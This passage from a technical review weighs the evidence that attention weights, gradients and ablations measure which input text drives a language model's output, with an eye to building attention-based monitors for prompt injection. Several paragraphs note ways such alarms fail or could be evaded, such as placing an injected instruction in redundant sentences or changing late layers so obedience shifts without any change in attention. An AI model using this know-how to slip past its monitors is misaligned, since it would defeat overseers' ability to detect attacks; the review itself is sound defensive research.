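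Removing the most attended item usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When the random item mattered more, the two had usually received similar weights. But the effects were often tiny. In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, only 8% to 12% of documents, depending on the dataset, had a decision that changed when the most attended sentence was removed but not when a random one was. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed the decision.

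Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and repeated this using the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. A better ranking should need fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, consistent with Jain and Wallace's results for averaging models.

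Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many combinations of weights unsurprisingly give the same result, but this does not show that any trained model would produce those weights.

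They ran four tests of their own on the same kind of recurrent classifier:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models whose attention was fixed to be the same for every word. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934 on two news tasks. They dropped both news tasks, on the grounds that attention cannot explain a model that does not need it.
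- **Repeated training.** They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. It was stable for short film reviews but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so alternative weights are less remarkable there.
- **Reuse in a simpler model.** They gave the learned weights to a network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews its F1 was 0.905 with the borrowed weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.863 with equal weights.
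- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked, though less dramatically than the search text by text. When they gave the adversary's weights to the simpler network, its F1 on film reviews dropped to 0.700, worse than with equal weights.

Among Jain and Wallace's classifiers, the lowest correlations were in the news tasks, for hockey and baseball. Even without the news tasks, τ between attention and gradients was only 0.37 to 0.47 on the remaining four. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that their results should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious.

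The reuse test matters more for designing monitors than the argument over the word "explanation". It shows that attention weights carry information about which words are useful for a task. An alarm could use that information even if the original model relied on other words.

None of these experiments involved a transformer, and Serrano and Smith noted that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently. Vashishth and colleagues also objected that the early papers covered too narrow a type of task and that attention explains more on other types, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023).

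### Attention in recent language models

Chlenski and colleagues tested attention while studying whether researchers can use open models to explain closed ones. Their main benchmark, BoolQ, consists of passages with true-or-false questions. They deleted each sentence of the prompt in turn, including the question and the system prompt, and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" over "false". They did this for 27,516 sentences from 3,270 prompts, with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

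For five open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they also collected the attention from the prompt's final position to every token. They combined it across all heads and layers using the mean, the maximum or attention rollout, then summed the scores within each sentence.

Mean attention was very similar across models, with a median r² of 0.904 between pairs. Even the smallest model, whose predictions differed sharply from the others', attended to much the same sentences. The effects of deleting a sentence agreed much less across models, with a median r² of 0.399 between open models and 0.451 across all eleven. Attention in one open model hardly predicted the deletion effects in another, with a median r² of 0.005 for mean attention and 0.003 for both maximum attention and rollout. On the other benchmarks, these medians were at most 0.053.

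Measurement noise cannot explain this, because the open models gave identical results on repeated runs. The similarity of attention across models does not suggest that it tracks influence, either. The Qwen models' agreement on deletion effects rose from 0.27 on the least confident fifth of prompts to 0.61 on the most confident fifth, while their agreement on rollout stayed at about 0.96 throughout.

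The choice of attention score also mattered. Mean and maximum attention were fairly similar, with an r² of 0.67 to 0.96, but neither had an r² above 0.054 with rollout. Two operators could therefore run the same model on the same prompt, both use attention, and get practically unrelated scores, so a claim that a sentence scored high on attention is incomplete without the aggregation method.

### Attention and effects in the same model

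The figures of 0.005 and below compare attention in one model with deletion effects in a different one. A runtime monitor would read attention from the same model that produced the output, and that attention might predict deletion effects better.

The similarity of attention across models limits how much better it can be. Suppose that attention in models S and T has a correlation of ρ, and that attention in S has a correlation of c with deletion effects in T. The correlation between attention and deletion effects within T can then be at most

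cρ + √((1 − c²)(1 − ρ²))

For a pair of models with the median values, ρ is √0.904 = 0.95 and c is √0.005 = 0.07, so the limit is 0.38 (r² = 0.14). Reaching it would require the small part of T's attention that S does not share to carry nearly all the information about T's deletion effects.

A more realistic assumption is that attention in S is related to effects in T only through effects in S. Since the median r² between effects in two open models is 0.399, the r² between attention and effects within one model would be about 0.005 / 0.399, or 0.013. The comparison across models therefore probably understates agreement by a factor of two or three, but the corrected value is still close to zero.

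### Signed effects and scores that are never negative

A larger distortion comes from the sign. Deleting a sentence can raise or lower the log-odds, but an attention score is never negative. Even an attention score exactly equal to the size of every effect could therefore have no correlation with the signed effects. Let p be the share of effects that are positive, and suppose that an effect's sign is unrelated to its size. For such a perfect score,

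r² ≤ (2p − 1)²

The limit is 0 if half the effects are positive, and 0.25 if three quarters are.

BoolQ is close to the worst case for comparing attention scores with signed effects. A sentence that supports the correct answer raises the log-odds of "true" if that answer is "true" and lowers them if it is "false". About 62% of the questions have the answer "true". If every sentence supported the correct answer, even a perfect measure of effect size would have an r² of at most (2 × 0.62 − 1)², or about 0.06. An observed r² of 0.005 therefore confirms that attention does not reveal the direction of an effect, but it is very little evidence about whether attention tracks the size.

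Jain and Wallace avoided this problem by using absolute gradients and absolute changes in probability. To address it, Chlenski and colleagues repeat their comparison with the sign removed in an appendix. In the table, each score comes from an open model, and the deletion effects come from another model. The last row shows how far deleting a sentence moves the model's final internal representation. Like leave-one-out, this measure requires an extra run for every sentence.

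| Score | Signed effect, all sentences | Size of effect, all sentences | Size, passage only | Size, passage only, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.136 | 0.114 |
| Maximum attention | 0.002 | 0.118 | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| Attention rollout | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| Movement of the representation | – | 0.108 | 0.425 | 0.398 |

For mean attention, removing the sign raises the median r² from 0.002 to 0.199. Part of this increase comes from the layout of the prompt. The question receives the most attention, and deleting it has the largest effect, so any score that singles out the question will have a fairly high r². An operator usually wants to know which sentence of a retrieved document mattered. Among the passage's sentences alone, r² is 0.136, and it falls to 0.114 after adjusting for sentence length, since longer sentences collect more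 attention.

An r² of 0.136 is a correlation of 0.37. An operator who used attention to predict how much each sentence matters would have a typical error only 7% smaller than one who gave every sentence the average value. The relationship is real but too weak to support a statement about any particular sentence.

These figures also come from pairs of different models, and the limit from the previous section is loose here. With a median r² of 0.199 for the size of effects, the value within a single model could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.49. Measuring it would only require comparing attention weights with ablations from the same model, ignoring signs and including only passage sentences.

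One smaller result does compare attention and behaviour in the same model. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines what happens when a model is told not to use a word it would otherwise have used with a probability of at least 0.8. The forbidden word inside the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. Attention was nearly the same whether or not the model obeyed, but these are averages over heads, so differences in individual heads could have cancelled out.

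### Gradients and ablations as yardsticks

Low agreement is evidence against attention only if the other method measures influence well. Jain and Wallace themselves warned against treating gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. Chaszczewicz reports that in 2021 Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of attribution methods and argued that agreement is not a proper test, since it assumes that one of the methods is nearly ideal.

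Some of this disagreement can be large even when both methods are correct, because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the input, while leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting parts of it entirely.

Ablation also has problems. Deleting a sentence may produce a text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the change in output can partly reflect the oddity of the input. Deleting a BoolQ question also differs from deleting a passage sentence, because it removes the task rather than a piece of evidence. Chlenski and colleagues point out that the answer "false" often depends on what the passage leaves out, which deleting a single sentence cannot reveal.

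Gradient methods also differ from one another in how well they match measured effects. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, studied conversations in which a user leads a model into an unsafe response over several turns. To find out which turns were responsible, they replaced a turn with neutral text, replayed the conversation and checked whether the response became safer. They measured each method's average precision, which is 100% if the method ranks every responsible turn above all the others. Gradient times input reached 83.1% and integrated gradients 76.0%. A probe they trained to find such turns reached 91.5%.

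The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labels of the same kind. Still, integrated gradients did seven points worse, even though it has the stronger theoretical justification of the two gradient methods. If attention had disagreed with integrated gradients on these conversations, that alone would not have shown which was wrong.

### A common test for attention and its rivals

A fairer comparison puts every method through the same test. Huang and Chan (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They used the raw attention in the last layer as their attention baseline.

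The test treats each token's score as a probability. In the sufficiency version, a token survives with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise the test replaces its vector with zeros. If the scores are faithful, the surviving tokens should largely preserve the model's output. In the comprehensiveness version, high-scoring tokens are the ones most likely to disappear, and faithful scores should produce a large change. Huang and Chan measure changes in the probabilities of the next token with the Hellinger distance H. If Δ is the distance from the original output after the perturbation, and Δ₀ is the distance when every input vector is zero, then

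sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

comprehensiveness = Δ / Δ₀

A flaw in an earlier version of the test put attention at a serious disadvantage. Methods with higher average scores kept more words, so they preserved the output better regardless of which words they kept. On film reviews with the Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and achieved a sufficiency of 0.132, while attention kept 17 and achieved 0.052.

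Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of survival equals a fixed value π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over five datasets, with a slash separating the two models' results. Value Zeroing is a perturbation method that sets token representations to zero and measures the effect.

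| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 / 0.365 | 0.779 / 0.499 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 / 0.461 | 0.768 / 0.507 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 / 0.467 | 0.878 / 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 / 0.467 | 0.878 / 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 / 0.458 | 0.864 / 0.499 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 / 0.463 | 0.766 / 0.516 |

On sufficiency, attention clearly beats random scores and comes within about 0.01 of every gradient method in the table. On comprehensiveness, attention does about as well as random scores for both models, while the gradient methods do much better than attention on one model and slightly worse on the other.

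The large gap on the first model comes from one dataset, BoolQ, where attention had a comprehensiveness of 1.57, compared with 1.89 for random scores and 2.15 to 2.23 for the gradient methods. Without BoolQ, attention would average 0.57, random scores 0.50 and the gradient methods 0.54 to 0.55. Chlenski and colleagues also based their main results on BoolQ, so it may be an unusually hard case for attention.

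By this measure, attention is not much less faithful than the gradient methods that earlier studies used to judge it, but neither attention nor any of these gradient methods is reliably better than chance. On one model's classifications of short film reviews, random scores had higher comprehensiveness than all of them. Huang and Chan also found that most methods outperformed random scores only when more than half of the input was to be kept (or, for comprehensiveness, removed).

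The test has two limits. Zeroed vectors are no more natural as inputs than deleted words, and attention from the last layer is only one possible score, so a mean over all layers or a selection of heads might do better or worse. Huang and Chan's method, which combines gradients with attention scores, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, at 0.919 and 0.520, but it did not have the same lead on sufficiency.

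### What agreement would license

If an operator compared mean attention with leave-one-out on a sample of real traffic and found an r² of 0.9 for the size of effects, attention could stand in for leave-one-out on similar prompts with less compute. The operator might use it to shortlist a few sentences from a long document, then delete only those to confirm their influence. With an r² of 0.136, the shortlist would often miss the sentence that influenced the output.

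Even an r² of 0.9 would leave a typical error about a third as large as the natural variation between sentences. Leave-one-out misses redundant text, and attention scores that matched it would too, so an instruction that an attacker had placed in two sentences could score near zero in both. The result would hold only for the model, prompt type and aggregation method that the operator had tested. These limits matter because results differed between recurrent and averaging encoders, and mean attention had almost no relationship with rollout.

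An attention-based alarm can be useful even when attention scores don't agree with gradient and perturbation methods. For example, an attack might be easy to detect because it draws unusual attention from the model to a web page, even if attention ranks the sentences on that page badly.

Good average agreement is far from enough to justify clearing an output because its attention score is low. A correlation pooled over thousands of sentences can be high even if attention scores completely fail to identify the decisive sentence in a few prompts, and an attacker would try to write prompts like those.

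## What randomization checks show about attention scores

A randomization check needs only one attribution method, unlike a comparison with gradients or ablations. It compares the method's attribution for an input before and after the model's weights are randomized or the model is retrained on random labels. If the two attributions are nearly the same, the scores depend little on what the model learned, so they cannot explain behaviour that it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced both versions of the check for image classifiers.

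### Random weights and random labels

For the weight check, Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random numbers and recomputed the attribution for the same image. They randomized the layers all at once, one at a time with the others intact, or in a cascade from the output down to the input. The cascade took 17 steps in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs.

The label check compares the attributions of two models on test images. One model is trained on the true labels, and the other is trained on shuffled labels until it reproduces more than 95% of them. The second model has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. If the images are CT scans and the labels are diagnoses, an explanation that stays the same after the diagnoses are shuffled gives no information about how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

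One of their similarity measures was Spearman's rank correlation. For n features without ties, where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

They computed it on the signed scores and on their absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. Low similarity counts as a pass, but there is no agreed cut-off. As a rough yardstick, Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between different attribution methods explaining the same prediction. If the maps from a trained and a random model correlate at 0.5, they are at least as similar as the maps two methods typically give for one model.

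Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training data. Someone debugging a classifier with this method would see almost the same map for a working model and a broken one.

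Adebayo and colleagues did not test transformers, but they noted that an attribution that does not depend on the weights may still reflect the network's architecture. In a transformer, the architecture can strongly affect attention scores.

### A structured map from position alone

In an untrained model, queries and keys are unrelated, so the scores entering the softmax are close to zero and each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and the tokens before it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) models this with a matrix in which token i gives weight 1/i to each of the first i positions. For three tokens, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

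After one layer, the last token has drawn equally on all three. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but position 2 now holds half of token 1, and position 3 holds a third of it. The combined shares are

token 1: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18

token 2: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18

token 3: 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18

Attention rollout first averages each matrix with the identity matrix, which changes the last two rows to (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/6, 4/6). The shares are then

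token 1: 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 4/6 × 1/6 = 23/72

token 2: 1/6 × 3/4 + 4/6 × 1/6 = 17/72

token 3: 4/6 × 4/6 = 32/72

| Combined attention of the last token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, no residual term | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, with residual term (rollout) | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The model has learned nothing, and the calculation never uses the text. Even so, the second row makes the output appear to depend mainly on the first token, and the third row makes it appear to depend more on the two ends than on the middle.

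The effect grows with depth. Let x be a token's position in a long prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without the residual term, Chowdhury derives the density of combined attention after H layers as

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

By this formula, the first tenth of the prompt gets 10% of the combined attention with one layer, 33% with two and 97% with six. Including the residual term at rollout's fixed weight of one half slows this shift toward the start of the prompt but doesn't prevent it, and the first tenth still gets about 99.9% after 24 layers. A rollout map of an untrained model can therefore appear to pick out one part of the prompt very clearly.

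Mean attention, by contrast, is flat across tokens when read from the final position of an untrained model, so it has no position pattern that an operator could mistake for an explanation. Summing it within sentences ranks them by length. But if the operator averages over all reading positions, early tokens again score higher, because more positions can attend to them. In the three-token example, averaging the rows of a single layer gives 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, the same shares that two layers gave before.

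Training does not necessarily remove these patterns. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that causal masking, the rule that tokens attend only backwards, favours early positions in deep networks, and that relative positional encodings only partly offset this. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) links the starting state to attention sinks. Under uniform attention, the output at position i is an average of i value vectors. If the vectors are independent, its variance is 1/i of a single vector's, so the first position has the highest variance before training begins. The study equalised the variance in a small 12-layer language model before training and found that the initial imbalance is causally related to the sinks that appear later.

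Some of the position pattern is also real influence. Chowdhury measured gradients, rather than attention, in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model reading 2,048 tokens. The gradients were large at the start and the very end, and small in between. Their rank correlation with the theoretical curve was 0.99. After training, the model kept this overall shape and added sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the peaks fell on the boundaries between them. So a gradient method could also give similar maps for a trained and an untrained language model, and both maps could be correct.

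*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compared rollout's position profile with the measured influence of tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must be shifted to match another. Rollout without a residual term had an average distance of 0.62, and the standard version with a fixed weight of one half did about as badly. Estimating the residual's weight separately for each layer reduced the distance to 0.09. For models with rotary positional encodings, the paper's version also uses the value and output matrices, so it is no longer a pure attention score. The profiles are averages over whole datasets, so the close match shows that the method captures the general effect of position, but not that it finds the decisive sentence in a particular prompt.

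Attention scores can fail a randomization check because the trained and untrained models share a position pattern, even when training has added usable information. Suppose that an untrained model gives five sentences scores of 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.23, and the trained model gives them 0.38, 0.13, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.21. The rank correlation is 0.70, high enough to suggest a failure, because most of the map comes from position. Subtracting the untrained scores leaves −0.02, −0.02, +0.07, −0.01 and −0.02, which shows that training raised only the third sentence's score. In 2024, Hsieh and colleagues subtracted an estimate of the position effect from a model's attention, and Chowdhury reports that this significantly improved the model's use of information in the middle of its context.

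### Attention does not depend on the output layer

A transformer uses some of its parameters only after it has computed all its attention weights, so randomizing those parameters cannot change the attention weights for a given text. This is true of the matrix that turns the final state into next-token probabilities, even though randomizing it makes the predictions meaningless. It is also true of the last layer's value matrices, output matrices and feed-forward network. At the first step of a top-down cascade, the similarity between the old and new attention maps is therefore always 1 for mean attention, maximum attention and rollout.

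For the same reason, a rollout map is identical whichever output is being explained, as Chefer and colleagues objected. *Protego* (2025), which develops a detector of manipulated images for vision transformers, uses a gradient-weighted version to get category-specific maps. This version depends on the chosen output, so its maps change as soon as the output layer does. Perturbation methods also respond immediately, because they measure the output directly. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) ran the cascade on four networks that classified wine quality or images, and found that removal-based attributions reliably passed.

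Two models can therefore have identical attention weights on a text and respond to it differently. For example, if fine-tuning changed only the last layer's value matrices, a model might begin to obey an instruction it used to ignore, while attending to it exactly as much as before. A monitor that uses only attention weights could not detect the change.

### Tests on trained transformers

Few studies test attention scores directly, and most of those use images. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (Liao, Gao and Zhang, 2025) tests a hybrid method. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and often collects information for its classification in a special class token. For every layer, the method multiplies the class token's attention to each patch by that patch's value vector. It then weights the entries of the result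 by their positive effect on the chosen category's score and adds up the layers. When Liao and colleagues randomized the attention layers of DeiT-small, a 12-layer model, in stages from the top down, the maps broke up, so they concluded that the method passes. They show example maps but report no similarity scores, so it is hard to say how much of the original pattern survived.

The same method also did well on another model, ViT-small, in a test that removed image patches in order of importance. The average probability of the predicted category during removal was 10.3%, compared with 11.9% for the attention-gradient method of Chefer and colleagues. A lower figure is better because it means the most important patches were removed first.

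*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compared attribution maps from before and after cascading randomization, for a transformer designed to make the role of each patch visible. Both the rank correlation and the Pearson correlation were low, although the Pearson correlation was higher. The two measures may differ more for rollout in a deep language model, where one early token can dominate the scores before and after randomization. The Pearson correlation would then be close to 1 even if the order of all other tokens had changed completely.

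Both positive results are for methods or architectures that go beyond ordinary attention weights, so they do not show that mean attention or rollout would pass. It would also be wrong to conclude that attention fails in general. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 models, including two vision transformers, and found that pretraining made explanations depend more on the learned weights. But their five methods used gradients or shuffled image patches rather than attention.

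For current language models, published randomization checks of attention scores appear to be scarce. The closest evidence with numbers comes from Rola, who compared trained attention matrices with random ones. Rola took the two tokens i and j whose attention patterns differ most, and tested whether each attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it:

aᵢᵢ ≥ aⱼᵢ and aⱼⱼ ≥ aᵢⱼ

Only 24% to 30% of random matrices met this condition. In two language models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, attention met it at every layer for essentially every input once Rola excluded the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Training had clearly changed the attention. However, when Rola gave random matrices just two generic features, a sink and extra attention from each token to itself, 58% to 63% of them met the condition. A difference from random matrices can therefore partly reflect patterns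 that are the same for every prompt, and these patterns do not identify the text behind a particular answer. RoBERTa and DistilBERT are also not decoder-only models.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. An operator could compute mean attention and rollout for an open model on a few hundred prompts, then randomize the weights and compute them again. The operator should compare the results both before and after removing the average score at each position, since a high similarity may otherwise reflect only the layout of the prompts.

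### Objections to the checks

Guided Backpropagation does badly in the weight check. But when Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) covered parts of an image and measured how the prediction changed, it clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, they traced this contradiction to two problems with the weight check.

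One is that it rewards noise. For two image patches A and B, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ stands for a mean, σ² for a variance, σ_AB for the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the patches have equal means and variances and the constants are negligible, this reduces to the correlation between them. A method that outputs fresh random numbers has an expected covariance of zero, so it gets almost the best possible result while explaining nothing. Gradients in many image networks resemble noise, which helps them pass. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since two random orderings are uncorrelated on average.

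The other problem is that a top-down cascade leaves part of the model intact. Binder and colleagues write the half-randomized model as g(φ(x)), where φ is the still-trained lower layers and g is the random layers above them. If φ does not respond to some part of the input, g cannot respond to it either. A faithful attribution must therefore give that part a score near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar. Skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, add to the effect. In ResNet-34, an image network with skip connections, randomizing a single late layer left the scores for the 1,000 categories strongly correlated with the originals. The explanation should not have changed much either, because the model had changed little.

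The residual stream gives transformers skip connections, so a partial cascade is probably hard to interpret for them too. This also weakens the result for the output layer. Attention maps that stay the same after that layer is randomized still accurately record what the heads attended to. They fail only as explanations of the output, which now depends differently on that information. Randomizing all layers at once avoids the problem of intact lower layers, but a method that produces only noise would still pass the check.

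*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these tests also depends on the task. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, a trained and a random network may both produce a map of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The study therefore used images containing two objects and trained one model to identify a digit and another to identify a shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random model, so Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed under these conditions.

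The same design would suit language models and needs no random weights. A document could contain two facts, with a separate question about each. Only the question changes, so an attention score that tracks use of the document should move from one fact to the other. If the score stays on whichever fact comes first, it mostly reflects position.

The result can also depend on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. In the original experiments, Adebayo and colleagues found that integrated gradients and gradient times input kept much of their similarity to the trained model's scores when they compared absolute values. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For gradient times input, randomizing the weights changes the gradient gᵢ in the score xᵢgᵢ, but |xᵢ| still makes scores large where the input is large, so the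 absolute values stay similar while the signs become random. Binder and colleagues cite later work in which integrated gradients passed once the signs were included. Attention weights have no sign, so they can only be tested on size. If a signed method passes more easily than attention, part of the difference may come from the signs rather than from greater dependence on the model.

Sarpong and Commey describe randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient. The noise example shows why they are not sufficient. The claim that they are necessary also needs qualifying, because a faithful score may stay similar after partial randomization or in an architecture that favours certain positions. The check is most informative when randomization destroys the behaviour under study but the scores stay almost identical. An operator could then rule out the score as an explanation. Passing the check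 would only justify going on to tests of faithfulness, such as those of Huang and Chan.

An alarm is judged by how well it separates attacks from harmless prompts, and a score that hardly depends on training might still do this, for instance because the attacks are longer or sit in a particular place. Computing the same score with an untrained model of the same architecture would show whether this is happening. If the AUROC barely fell, the alarm would be responding to the layout of the test prompts rather than to anything the trained model does with them.

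### Random heads as a control

Many attention-based methods use only a few heads, chosen because they attend to the right tokens on a set of examples. A similar randomization check can test this selection by leaving the model unchanged and choosing heads at random. If random heads work equally well, the selection procedure has not found especially useful heads. The random heads should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, since heads at different depths can differ for reasons unrelated to the selection.

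Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied this control to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. They ranked its heads by how much attention each gave to the image region that a question was about, and kept the top 100, about 9% of all heads. They obtained 12 sets of heads by varying the type of question, the text positions where they measured attention, and the image collection.

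To test whether the model needed a set of heads, they blocked those heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the correct answer to a four-choice question fell. They subtracted the fall for an image that showed none of the possible answers. The table gives the resulting necessity scores, with a slash separating the scores for the two image collections.

| Heads blocked | Necessity score |
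|---|---|
| Chosen with questions such as "Find the truck.", attention read from the question's words | 0.116 / 0.126 |
| Chosen with the same questions, attention read from the last prompt token | 0.002 / −0.002 |
| The 100 heads with the most attention to images overall | −0.002 |
| Sets built to damage the model in general | At most 0.025 |
| Average of 250 random sets from the same layers | 0.002 / −0.001 |

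The two sets in the first row lay 17 and 19 standard deviations above their random controls, so the model evidently relied on these heads. But blocking the heads that attended most to images had no measurable effect, so high attention did not indicate that the model needed a head. When Kadir and Sonntag changed only the positions from which they read the attention, about half of the top 100 heads were replaced. Reading it from the last prompt token, a common choice, did not identify necessary heads in this model, but it did in Qwen3.5-9B, one of the other models they tested.

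The number of random sets matters. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the chosen one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

With 20 random sets, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, which is too high to be significant after correcting for 12 comparisons. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 sets for the two strongest cases, which lowered the minimum to 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction.

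They also tested steering by forcing the heads in a set to attend to one of four pictures in a grid. The steering score was the probability of the correct answer when they steered towards the right picture, minus its probability when they steered towards a wrong one. None of the 12 sets did significantly better than random heads from the same layers. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with a single random set could have made almost any selection look good or bad. Two earlier studies of such heads each used just one random set. The result applies to the very strong steering used in one of those studies, and a small pilot suggested that weaker steering might separate some of the chosen sets from random ones.

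A developer can test a monitor built on selected heads in the same way. If the chosen heads detect injected instructions with an AUROC of 0.95, and 250 random sets from the same layers range from 0.90 to 0.96, the alarm may still be useful, but the developer has no grounds for calling the chosen heads the model's injection detectors. If all the random sets stay below 0.70, the chosen heads carry more information about attacks than random ones. To show that the model also uses those heads when it follows an injected instruction, the developer must block them and check whether the model stops following the instruction.

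## Fitting attention weights to measured ablation effects

Giving each attention head its own coefficient allows finer distinctions than choosing a hundred heads and ignoring the rest. This method sets the coefficients by comparing attention weights with the measured effects of removing text. A weighted sum over a thousand heads can predict the effect of an ablation even when a single head's weight explains the output poorly.

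Suppose that removing each of three sentences lowers the log-odds of a response by 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1. One attention head gives these sentences weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0, 0.2 and 0.7. Averaging the two heads ranks the third sentence highest, even though removing it has the smallest effect. Multiplying the first head's weights by 3.3 and the second's by −0.3, then adding them, gives 1.98, 0.27 and 0.12, which is close to the measured effects. A close fit is unsurprising with two coefficients and only three sentences, so the method needs to be tested by applying the same coefficients to a new prompt.

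### How AT2 sets the coefficients

Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed this idea into a method called Attribution with Attention (AT2). The method scores parts of the prompt, which they call "sources".

The method first pools the attention. For a response of |Y| tokens, it adds up the attention that head h in layer l gives to all the tokens j in source s, and averages over the response tokens t:

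Aₗₕ(s) = (1 / |Y|) Σₜ Σⱼ aₜⱼ⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾

The source's score is the weighted sum of these numbers, with one coefficient θ per head:

τ(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(s)

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablated each of 2,000 training examples 32 times. In each ablation, they removed each source with probability one half by blocking all attention to it, then measured the probability of the original response. The predicted result of an ablation is the sum of the scores of the remaining sources. All coefficients start equal, so the score is initially the same as average attention. An optimiser then adjusts them to maximise the Pearson correlation between the predicted sums and the logits of the measured probabilities.

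After that, scoring a new output takes only pooling and multiplication, whereas ContextCite, the earlier method from the same group, needs new ablations and a new fit for every output. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. Compared with a method that takes 32 passes per output, it saves compute overall after about 2,000 outputs.

A coefficient can correct for a head that writes almost nothing or usually works against the response, but not for differences between tokens within a head. In the earlier two-token example, A suppressed the output and B supported it, yet any single coefficient gives both tokens scores with the same sign. One token's score will therefore have the wrong sign unless the attention weights in other heads distinguish the two.

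Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits. A sum of separate scores leaves out interactions between sources, as when one sentence matters only if another is present. Attention also reflects the whole distribution of possible next tokens. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its attention heads probably attend to text relevant to both, although it will write only one.

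### The linear datamodeling score and the top-k drop

Two measures test whether scores predict ablation effects on new prompts. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a researcher runs m random ablations and records the probability fₖ of the original response after each one. The predicted value f̂ₖ is the sum of the scores of the sources that ablation k left in place. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists:

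LDS = ρ(f₁, …, fₘ; f̂₁, …, f̂ₘ)

Suppose three sentences have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four ablations leave the first and second sentences, the first and third, the second and third, and the third alone. Adding the scores of the remaining sentences gives predictions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. If the measured probabilities are 0.80, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.15, only the top two predictions are in the wrong order, and the LDS is 0.8.

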